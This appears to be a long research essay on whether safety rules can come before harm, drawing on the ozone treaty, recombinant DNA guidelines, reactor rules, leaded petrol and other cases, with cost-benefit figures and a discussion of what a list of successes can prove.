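Biologists had been catching diseases from their own experiments for decades. A 1976 survey by the microbiologist Robert Pike covered 3,921 laboratory infections. Fewer than a fifth followed a known accident, so in most cases nobody could say exactly how the germ had escaped. Scientists from other fields were moving quickly into this kind of research at the time, and Grace notes that they had no established safety habits to learn.

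Polio vaccine used from 1955 to 1963 accidentally gave people SV40, the virus in Janet Mertz's abandoned experiment. Manufacturers had made the vaccine in monkey cells that carried the virus, which scientists discovered only in 1960. The US government required manufacturers to keep the virus out of new vaccine from 1961 but did not recall what they had already made. In 2002 a review by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, found too little evidence to say whether the contaminated vaccine had caused cancer.

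The 1976 guidelines still count as coming before any harm from recombinant DNA, because the germs in these infections were all natural. But the infections are evidence against the criticism that the biologists were worrying about something that could not happen. Germs did escape from laboratories, and a tumour virus had got into millions of people without anyone noticing. The biologists were guessing only about whether the new hybrids would be dangerous once they escaped.

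### How much ozone had gone by 1987

Ozone loss was already large when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The following month, ozone over Antarctica was roughly half its late-1970s level. An international panel reported in March 1988 that ozone had also fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969 between about the latitudes of New Orleans and Reykjavik, where a large part of the world's population lives.

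Ozone loss in the north was small enough for natural variation to hide it for years. In hindsight, measurements from Halley Bay show that ozone over Antarctica had started to fall by the late 1970s. The American spray can ban may therefore have come slightly after the damage began, though nobody could have known that in 1978. When a hazard builds up slowly, the first harm can occur well before anyone notices it.

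### What the rules averted

A rule that comes before any harm does not necessarily prevent it. Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They thought deliberate precaution might explain the record, but they also considered luck and the possibility that some of the harm had not appeared yet. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

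The best estimate of this kind is for ozone. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which governments never limited ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, production in 2065 would be ten times what it was in 1987.

Their model calculated the chemistry, the sunlight and the winds together, because each affects the others. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so when ozone disappears the air cools. The cooling changes the winds that carry ozone around the world and can set off new chemical reactions.

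In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The large losses near the poles lasted all year instead of only in spring. By 2060, skin-burning radiation in summer had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

The strangest result was that ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. More air rising from below had cooled the region enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

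The figure of 67 per cent overstates what the treaty achieved. The simulation assumes that governments would have done nothing for eighty years as the ozone layer thinned, but the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, and the Antarctic hole was alarming people by 1985. Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would probably have agreed on a treaty later. The protocol's benefit is therefore the damage it prevented by coming sooner, and nobody knows how much sooner it came.

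The tropical collapse is better evidence for acting early, because it depends less on guessing what politicians would have done. Someone watching only that part of the atmosphere would have seen nothing wrong for decades. By the time it changed, the air would have held enough chlorine to keep destroying ozone for decades more. Nobody can check a prediction about a world that never existed, and the models of the early 1980s missed the Antarctic hole entirely. But Newman and colleagues did know about the reactions that those models left out.

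The Moon had no germs, so everybody would have stayed healthy even if the quarantine had leaked. There is therefore no health effect to estimate.

The recombinant DNA case is nearly as uninformative. Tests showed that weakened laboratory bacteria were very poor at spreading disease, so the thousands of uneventful experiments are not evidence that the guidelines worked. The guidelines may have prevented harm in the few areas where they banned experiments outright, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin, but there is no record of what laboratories would have done without the ban.

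The guidelines probably helped prevent infections from ordinary germs, though these were not their main target. According to Grace, both Paul Berg and the geneticist George Church think that encouraging physical safety precautions was one of Asilomar's most important results. Safety cabinets and better habits protect people from ordinary germs too, and Pike's survey suggests there were many infections to prevent.

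The hazard from reactors was certainly real, and the best evidence comes from comparing two accidents. Windscale, which had no containment building, released about 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine, while Three Mile Island, which had one, released about 15. This comparison overstates the benefit of containment, because the two reactors had very different designs and much of the iodine at Three Mile Island dissolved in water. But the AEC had required a strong building as a backup in case all the other safeguards failed, and nearly all of them did fail at Three Mile Island in 1979.

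Windscale had one early precaution, the filters that the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding to the tops of the chimneys late in construction, at considerable expense. People called them Cockcroft's Folly. During the fire they caught much of the radioactive dust but did little to stop the iodine.

### Borrowed disasters

A sceptic could accept all these dates and still say that none of the rules really came before the harm, because each drew on lessons from a disaster in a related field.

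Reactor safety rules drew heavily on lessons from injuries caused by X-rays and radium, not by reactors. Early users of X-rays and radium suffered skin damage, sterility and cancer, and in 1934 an American committee responded by recommending a daily exposure limit of 0.1 roentgen, a unit of radiation. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), experts later gave up the idea that any dose was certainly harmless, and by 1948 they had halved the limit. The AEC adopted the experts' limits for workers in its rules for private reactors, which took effect in 1957, and set the limit for the public at a tenth of the workers' level.

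Public fear also came from earlier experience with nuclear weapons. Mazuzan and Walker describe the effect of two best-sellers, John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and a doctor's log of the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini, *No Place to Hide*. The tests convinced the doctor that radioactivity could affect land and people for centuries.

Rules in other fields also drew on earlier harms. The health officials who made NASA quarantine its astronauts used powers that governments had created to stop epidemics. The Red Cross campaigned against blinding lasers with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

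The sceptic is mostly right about the history. But every new hazard resembles something, so if any resemblance to an earlier disaster made a rule a reaction, no rule could count as early. A more useful approach is to treat experience of similar hazards as another possible condition that enables early rules, and to ask what it contributes. Regulators learned from X-ray injuries roughly how much radiation was too much. Hiroshima mainly gave the public a reason to care, though a somewhat misleading one, since a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb.

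The spray can ban relied least on precedent. Doctors knew that ultraviolet light caused skin cancer, and there had been an argument about supersonic airliners, but nobody had observed human damage to the ozone layer. The officials who banned the cans relied mostly on calculations. A society can evidently act on a new hazard without a close precedent, at least when replacing the product is as easy as switching to a roll-on deodorant.

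Precedents alone don't guarantee early safety rules either. Britain knew about X-ray injuries and Hiroshima, and British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, yet Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate only after the Windscale reactor fire. The British state may have seen less need to license its early reactors because it owned them, though the American government also owned its reactors in 1947 and still asked a committee of outsiders to look for reasons not to build them.

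## How much depends on precaution being cheap and substitutes being available?

Switching from a spray can to a roll-on deodorant costs a consumer almost nothing, so the 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans is weak evidence that people will pay for precaution. The Montreal Protocol is a harder test, because it also covered refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics, for which nobody was yet selling a good replacement for CFCs. It can be compared with the Kyoto Protocol, a similar treaty to limit greenhouse gases that governments agreed on in 1997 and the United States never joined.

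Ozone loss and climate change both come from gases that many countries emit and that stay in the air for a very long time, and no country can solve either problem alone. Sunstein, a law professor, argues that the United States led on the ozone treaty because Americans expected to gain far more from it than it would cost them, and rejected the climate treaty because they expected to lose from it.

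### The American sums

Sunstein compares two sets of estimates from the time. The ozone figures come from EPA, in 1985 dollars, and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in 1990 dollars. Both sets count only costs and benefits to the United States.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
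| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | 4 cents |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | About zero | $325 billion | About zero |

Nearly all the estimated benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from preventing skin cancer deaths. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) projected that without controls, half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100, causing about 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075. It multiplied the number of deaths a rule would prevent by a standard value for preventing one death, and counted future benefits as worth less than present ones.

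*Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a White House memo for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, makes a simpler calculation. It estimates that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 per cent would avoid about 992,900 American deaths, a benefit it values at $1,328 billion, or about $1.3 million per death. That is about a hundred times the cost, which it puts at $13 billion at most.

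Moore assumed that people would not change their behaviour as the ozone thinned. Even if hats and better treatment for skin cancer would have prevented nine-tenths of those deaths anyway, the benefit would still be ten times the cost. The benefits EPA expected from healthier crops, more fish and fewer cataracts were roughly equal to the cost of the treaty on their own, at between $12 billion and $37 billion depending on how strict the rule was.

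The costs are also disputed. Lieberman (2010), in *The High Cost of Cool*, puts the cost of ending CFC production at $445 to $994 per American household and accuses the government of playing it down. With roughly 100 million households, the total is $45 billion to $100 billion. That is several times EPA's figure, but it covers a full phase-out, while EPA's covers only the 50 per cent cut of 1987. It is still a small fraction of the benefits EPA expected.

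A worldwide estimate that Sunstein adapts from a Canadian study gives a much lower ratio of benefits to costs, about five to one. It puts the number of skin cancer deaths the treaty would prevent by 2060 at about 333,500, far fewer than EPA expected in the United States alone over a longer period. The exact ratio is therefore not very reliable, but the treaty's benefits exceed its costs in all these estimates.

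Kyoto's expected cost to the United States exceeded its expected benefit because the treaty would have achieved little, even though the hazard was large. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide damage from climate change at about $4 trillion. But Kyoto set no limits for China, India or other developing countries, and Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They estimated that it would cost the United States between $91 billion and $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Even the lowest figure was more than seven times the expected benefit.

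### Why acting alone was worthwhile

Many international problems are *prisoner's dilemmas*. Each country does better by leaving the work to others, whatever the others do, but if every country does this, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each country therefore needs a treaty it can enforce, because without one it would be foolish to act.

On EPA's figures, the United States was not in that position over ozone. If it acted alone, ozone loss in 2050 would be 10.4 per cent instead of 15.7 per cent. By 2100 other countries' emissions would cancel almost all of this benefit, and the loss would be 49 per cent instead of 50. But delaying the loss by several decades would still spare many Americans from cancer, which is why acting alone was worth $1,373 billion. If other countries joined, the loss in 2100 would be only 1.2 per cent, and the United States would gain another $2,200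 billion at no extra cost. It would therefore benefit from obeying a treaty even if no other country did.

The costs and benefits were different for other countries. Developing countries would accept limits only if they got money and extra time. Sunstein suggests that some of them had less to gain because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. Self-interest was enough to make the United States act, but it would not have persuaded all the others to join.

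### Whether the sums decided anything

American diplomats were negotiating seriously by December 1986 and proposed eventual cuts of about 95 per cent. Moore sent his memo on 15 May 1987. Five days later the Domestic Policy Council, a committee of senior officials, met to decide how far the United States should go. The meeting "failed to resolve deep agency divisions", according to a State Department briefing, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987).

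In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council told Reagan that a 20 per cent cut was economically justified, and that deeper cuts probably were too. Reagan sent his instructions on 25 June, according to *Memo Review of President Reagan's memo to Domestic Policy Council Members, 06/25/1987* (El Jawhari, Gordon and colleagues, 2025). *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024), a collection of declassified papers, concludes that the economists' analysis "helped tip the scales" and that Reagan overruled opponents in his Cabinet.

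The analysis therefore helped stop the administration from retreating, but it cannot explain why American diplomats had asked for such large cuts. It also supported the first step much more strongly than the second. On Moore's figures, the freeze and the 20 per cent cut would prevent about 93 per cent of the deaths that a 50 per cent cut would prevent.

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, a guest post on the political scientist Roger Pielke's blog, goes further and denies that cost-benefit analysis played a decisive role. In his account, officials at EPA, NASA and the State Department worked with atmospheric scientists to push the treaty through, despite Reagan's long resistance. He seems right about the policy's origins, but he understates the importance of June 1987, when Reagan declined to side with the treaty's opponents.

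Magraw, who worked in government between 1992 and 2001, criticizes Sunstein's account of Kyoto in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*. He recalls that no agreed cost-benefit analysis had much influence on climate policy, and he blames a Congress hostile to regulation and an administration close to the oil industry. When one of his staff asked President George W. Bush in 2001 why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol, Bush replied that it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw also thinks that estimates for climate change are too speculative to use, because nobody can put a price on a catastrophe such as the Gulf Stream stopping.

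He points out that the Senate never voted on Kyoto. Its unanimous vote came earlier in 1997, on a resolution opposing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. But that resolution fits Sunstein's argument quite well. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough idea of who would pay and how little they would get for it.

### DuPont and the missing substitutes

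The expected cost of the Montreal Protocol depended on whether anyone could replace CFCs. DuPont was the company best placed to know, with more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it fought the ban on CFCs in spray cans, warning that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health.

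DuPont was looking for replacements at the same time. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. DuPont then stopped looking because the political pressure had faded, the National Academy of Sciences was lowering its estimates of ozone loss, and no customer would pay several times as much for a new coolant while the old one was legal. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, gave up its research at about the same time.

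CFCs were also becoming a poor business. The spray can ban had left American factories with spare capacity, and prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled continued growth in world production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September, after the industry's trade association had switched to supporting an international limit, DuPont announced that it supported one too.

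Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain DuPont's commercial reasons for supporting a limit on CFCs. A limit would force customers to look for replacements, which DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of CFCs. Only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. People buying refrigerators would hardly notice the increase, because the coolant was a small part of the price. Unlike American rules alone, a treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

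DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. In March 1988, less than a week after an international panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. One manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may well be true, since the company had already concluded in 1986 that its future business would be in substitutes.

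Historians still disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. Dialogue Earth's article supports the first view and treats DuPont's early inventions as the start of a virtuous circle. DeSombre disagrees. She finds that DuPont resumed its research on substitutes only in 1986, when new rules looked likely, and had no secret programme before then, although European officials suspected one. That year the trade association still insisted that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future.

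The dates suggest that both sides are partly right. Chemists had found promising molecules by 1980, but companies turned them into products only under the threat of regulation. If governments had waited until substitutes were on sale, they might have waited indefinitely, because DuPont had no reason to sell them. But the industry conceded in 1986 that it might have substitutes within about five years, and it could hardly have done so without the earlier research. Maxwell and Briscoe think this admission greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. So an early rule may be possible once experts know roughly how to make a substitute, even if none is on sale.

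Governments also made substitutes cheaper by comparison. From 1990 the United States taxed CFCs, starting at $1.37 a pound for the most common types and reaching $5.35 by 1995. Some customers found cheaper alternatives than the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell them. Electronics companies that had used a CFC to clean circuit boards switched to water or to processes that needed no cleaning.

### Europe had the same science

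European governments had access to the same research as the Americans, but most opposed strict limits until 1987. Sunstein attributes much of their opposition to money. European companies still sold large amounts of CFCs for spray cans and dominated the export trade. US producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban, and European producers had overtaken them. ICI was Britain's largest industrial firm, and its exports earned the country foreign currency.

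In 1983 the United States, which had already banned CFC spray cans, proposed that other countries do the same. This would have cost Americans almost nothing but would have hurt ICI and its European rivals. European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". France, Italy and Britain were still arguing that they should wait and learn more when the final negotiations began.

The European public cared less about ozone than Americans did, so economic interest was not the only difference. A lack of substitutes cannot explain Europe's position on spray cans, because Americans had been using alternatives for years and British shoppers could have done the same. The British government listened to ICI, for which the switch would have been expensive, even though it would have been cheap for Britain as a whole.

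The 50 per cent cut agreed at Montreal was a compromise between the American proposal and a European offer to freeze production. Grundmann partly credits Europe's retreat to the German Greens, who had recently entered parliament, and says that other members of the European Community outmanoeuvred Britain. By 1990 ICI had decided that it could make money from substitutes, and the Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

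### The same treaty without a profitable substitute

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, helps test this explanation. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) compares how the same treaty dealt with CFCs and methyl bromide. American farmers used methyl bromide mostly to sterilise soil before planting tomatoes and strawberries. Its manufacturers, unlike DuPont, had no replacement to sell.

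In 1997 governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, with some exemptions. A company that wanted an exemption for CFCs had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that losing it would cause a "significant market disruption". The treaty's technical committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses, but some of its members represented manufacturers and disputed such findings.

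At a meeting in 2003, an American delegate warned that refusing exemptions could destroy support for the treaty in the United States. The other members reluctantly allowed the country almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, and by 2009 it held more than 90 per cent of all exemptions in the world. The rule still had a large effect, as American exemptions for 2007 came to a little over 5,000 tonnes, about a fifth of what the country had used in 1991. The treaty still worked when nobody could profit from the change, but more slowly.

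This is also why DeSombre warns against treating CFCs as a typical case. They were a small group of artificial chemicals with a limited range of uses, and the companies that caused the problem could make money by solving it. Greenhouse gases come from a far wider range of activities, and the oil and coal industries had no equivalent of DuPont to lobby for Kyoto.

### What the other rules cost

Nobody seems to have done a full sum like EPA's for the other early rules, so ranking them involves some guesswork. This is a rough order from cheapest to most expensive, relative to what the people who had to obey were trying to do:

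| Rule | Cost to those who had to obey | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning bans | Almost nothing, since few people wanted a clone | Scientists and clinics obeyed |
| Blinding laser protocol | A weapon of limited military value | Armies obeyed |
| Limits on heritable editing | Little for most couples, who can screen embryos instead | Nearly all scientists obeyed, but He Jiankui did not |
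| Lunar quarantine | Under a tenth of 1 per cent of Apollo's budget for the laboratory | NASA paid, but would not risk the crew or the schedule |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Months of delay, then special laboratories | Most biologists obeyed, some carelessly |
| American spray can ban | About half of the American market for CFCs | Producers fought it, but their customers were already leaving |
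| Montreal Protocol | About $21 billion in the United States | Large American producers supported it, European ones resisted |
| Reactor rules | Remote sites, containment buildings and later redesigns | Government laboratories mostly agreed, private companies bargained |

The order depends on which burdens are counted. The lunar quarantine cost little money, but a stricter one would have put the crew at considerable risk. For a company hoping to sell edited embryos, the ban is costly because it rules out the entire business.

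People sometimes accepted expensive precautions, usually because somebody else was paying or because the alternative was worse. The Atomic Energy Commission moved a reactor from Chicago to Idaho with public money. Utilities paid for containment buildings partly because these let them build reactors near their customers. DuPont accepted the end of a major product because it expected to sell a more profitable one.

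Janet Mertz gave up her tumour virus experiment in 1971, although no rule required it and she received no such compensation. She may have lost the credit for inventing gene cloning as a result.

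## Which conditions recur, and can so few cases show that they matter?

Janet Mertz made some sacrifice in giving up her experiment, so having an easy precaution to take cannot be the only condition that leads to early restraint. This table compares eight early rules on seven conditions. "Partly" means a condition held weakly, or for only some of the people involved.

| Rule | Vivid scientific warning | Few actors | Cheap precaution or substitute | Control point | No entrenched industry | Alarm from those doing the work | Fear of harsher rules |
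|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lunar quarantine | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American spray can ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| European cloning ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
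| European limit on heritable editing | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Blinding laser protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Scientists gave a specific and frightening warning in nearly every case. The 1997 limit on heritable editing fits this condition least well, because nobody yet had an easy way to edit an embryo. Most of the activities involved few people or organisations. The Montreal Protocol fits this second condition only partly, because a handful of companies made most CFCs but two dozen governments had to sign.

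Most people lost little by giving up spray cans, clones, edited embryos or blinding lasers. The other precautions were harder to bear because they delayed research, complicated a Moon landing or required heavy buildings. Officials could enforce some rules by withholding reactor fuel, research grants or permission for astronauts to come home. They could restrict CFC sales and license fertility clinics only within their own countries, and nobody had such means of enforcing rules on an army.

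Only the CFC rules affected a large established industry. Physicists warned about their own work on reactors, and biologists about their own work on recombinant DNA. Outsiders raised the alarm about the Moon missions, the ozone layer and lasers, and ethicists and politicians gave many of the warnings about cloning and gene editing. Biologists feared laws from Congress, and American CFC producers feared rules that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. Health officials might have turned NASA's crew away, and the Pentagon may have accepted a narrow laser ban to protect its other lasers.

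A warning, few actors and a bearable cost are therefore at least partly present in all eight cases, but on a strict reading no condition is fully present in all of them. These entries are judgements, and knowing that each case ended in a rule makes it tempting to be generous.

### What a list of successes can prove

A condition is *necessary* for early rules if they never happen without it, and *sufficient* if they always happen with it. A list of successes can show that a condition is not necessary. The laser protocol shows that early rules don't require control points, and the spray can ban shows that they can happen even where an industry is entrenched. If every success has a certain condition, that condition may be necessary. But the list cannot show that a condition is sufficient, because it leaves out the technologies that had the condition and got no early rule.

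Suppose experts have given early warnings about 100 technologies, 60 of which have few actors. Governments write early rules for six of those 60 and for none of the other 40. Every success then has few actors, but so do 54 failures. Learning that a technology has few actors should raise the estimated chance of an early rule only from 6 per cent to 10 per cent.

The pattern may also be a coincidence. If 60 per cent of all technologies have few actors, and this makes no difference to regulation, the chance that five successes out of five will have few actors is

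0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

An 8 per cent chance is fairly low, but it applies only to a condition that somebody picked in advance. If a researcher checks seven unrelated conditions, each equally common, the chance that at least one of them will turn up in all five cases is

1 − (1 − 0.08)⁷ ≈ 0.43

The result also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 90 per cent of technologies have it, all five successes will have it by chance 59 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the percentage for any of the conditions in the table.

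The eight rules are not all independent, so they probably count as closer to five or six cases. Two dealt with the same chemicals, and the Council of Europe produced two others within about a year. Joshua Lederberg links another two, since he worried about germs from space and later advised Paul Berg on recombinant DNA.

A better test would start with a sample of hazards chosen without regard to what governments did about them. Percival describes Jonathan Wiener's use of a sample of 100 risks, but Wiener was comparing how cautious American and European regulators were, not testing what leads to early rules. The best check available for early rules is to look for technologies that met the conditions and still got no rule.

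### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol, at a cost of a penny, stopped engine knock. Knock is a fault in how the fuel burns, and it limited the power of cars. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research and later developed CFCs, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005).

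People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the company about the risk. Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data (Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Sales began in February 1923. In 1924 General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive, and deliberately kept the word "lead" out of the name.

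In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within about a week. Seven others had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. The bans were a reaction to the workers' deaths, but they came early for the larger hazard, the slow poisoning of the public by exhaust fumes.

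The federal Bureau of Mines then announced that the danger in the streets seemed remote. General Motors had paid for the bureau's animal experiments under a contract that let the company control the results. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so "insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed, as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts.

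The Public Health Service called a conference in Washington on 20 May, which lasted less than seven hours. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". Hamilton pointed out that even if an employer might control conditions inside a factory, nobody could control them across a whole country. The company suspended sales while a committee of medical experts studied the question.

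Kovarik is right that the companies also misled the public by insisting that there was no substitute. In October 1921 Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, which also prevented knock. According to a government report printed a week before the conference, some two dozen countries routinely used such blends. But alcohol was not as cheap as lead. A blend needed 10 to 20 per cent alcohol to match a penny's worth of lead, and estimates of alcohol's price ranged from ten cents to two dollars a gallon.

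The committee had about seven months and examined 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided proper regulations controlled the fuel's use. It warned that longer exposure might reveal harm that its small study had missed, and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon. The company agreed at once, which removed the pressure for a law.

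The government did not continue the research, and the industry paid for almost all of it for about forty years. The dominant expert, Robert Kehoe, was the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He compared workers who handled the additive with other workers in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that the northern hemisphere's air contained about a thousand times the natural amount of lead.

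The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline in February 1972, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, and issued one the following year. The manufacturers challenged it in court and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the limit by five votes to four. American cars were by then releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year.

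Leaded petrol had a clear early warning, very few makers, an industry only two years old, a single product that officials could ban, and at least a partial substitute. These conditions are evidently not sufficient, even together. The companies also feared harsher rules. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, recalled that the directors were "in a blue funk" after the deaths. But their fear led them to suspend sales and accept a mild voluntary limit, which helped them avoid a law for almost fifty years.

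A national authority with the power and duty to act on incomplete evidence seems to have been missing. Percival notes that before modern regulatory programmes, officials usually responded to such incidents by convening experts. In practice, the health scientists had to prove that the fuel was dangerous, and the company controlled most of the research that might have done so. By contrast, when DuPont fought the ban on CFC spray cans in the 1970s, it faced the EPA and an independent assessment by the National Academy of Sciences.

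### Asbestos and messages to space

Asbestos is a less surprising failure. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but asbestos came to have a great many makers and users. In 1989, after a ten-year investigation, the EPA banned nearly all remaining uses in the United States. A court struck down the ban because the agency had not compared, for each product, the costs and benefits of a ban with those of every milder option.

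A stranger failure comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how, around 2005, some people in the field became enthusiastic about sending powerful messages into space, and some colleagues objected that this might attract hostile aliens. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to send messages, but it was never adopted. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more.

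Few people can send such messages, and they would give up almost nothing by not sending them. No industry depends on the messages, and insiders themselves warned of the danger. But there is no control point, and many people probably find the hazard hard to take seriously. If that is the reason, a warning has to be credible to outsiders as well as vivid.

### Counting late rules and false alarms

The largest collection of failures is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume, published in 2001, covers fourteen hazards. The editors asked the writer of each case study when the first credible warning came, what regulators did and when, what this cost or saved, and what others could learn from it. The gap between the warning and effective action was decades in many cases and over a century in a few.

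*Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter of the European Environment Agency's volume, traces many of the delays to information that did not reach officials or that they discounted. When British officials assured the public that mad cow disease was not a danger to people, they cited a lack of evidence, but nobody was looking for any. Vets identified the disease in 1986, but the research that eventually showed that cows passed it to their calves did not start until 1989.

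The agency was looking for failures, so its list is biased in the opposite direction from a list of successes, but the two overlap. The agency lists CFCs as a late lesson, although the treaty that restricted them is the most famous early success. Governments acted thirteen years after the warning but before most of the damage, so both descriptions are fair.

Before the first volume came out, the editors invited industry to send examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few works by critics of regulation.

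To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to involve an official measure, not just public worry, and scientists had to be at least 67 per cent confident that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence was still unsettled for another third. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, or critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Hansen and Tickner accepted four:

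- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected a disease to ruin the crop again.
- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole American population against swine flu. It reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. The official who recommended it was David Sencer, who had earlier chaired the committee on the lunar quarantine.
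- From 1977 saccharin had to carry a cancer warning in the United States, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that it does not affect people in this way.
- The Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow irradiated food.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count does not support this very well. They upheld four of 88 accusations of false alarm, but the share of early rules that proved unnecessary could be much higher. The lunar quarantine was a false alarm by their definition but is not among the four, so they missed at least one. They also admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that agencies are so reluctant to act early that they have few chances to raise a false alarm.

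*True Warnings and False Alarms*, in Resources, describes a count that started from warnings instead. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had identified, and judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. This is a much higher rate of false alarms, but it covers only warnings that became news, many of which never led to a rule. Warnings from scientists at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates, which is a reason for governments to pay more attention to scientists' warnings.

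### Strategy against circumstance

Morone and Woodhouse put more weight on what regulators do than on the conditions they happen to face. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, ozone loss and the greenhouse effect, and were surprised by how sensibly American regulators had behaved. They describe five strategies:

- **Protect against the worst outcome.** Regulators can ban an activity, limit it, contain it, add safeguards that stop an error from becoming an accident, or reduce the damage afterwards.
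- **Err on the side of caution.** They can plan for the worst case and make those who want to go ahead prove that it is safe.
- **Test the hazard.** In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make reactors unstable, so they let it boil in small experimental ones. The reactors stayed stable, and boiling-water reactors became a standard design.
- **Learn from experience.** Regulators should prepare in advance to notice errors, instead of waiting for them to become obvious.
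- **Set priorities.** Toxicologists had tested only about two thousand of more than sixty thousand commercial chemicals adequately for cancer, so somebody had to choose which to examine next.

Morone and Woodhouse think that the handling of recombinant DNA came closest to combining all five.

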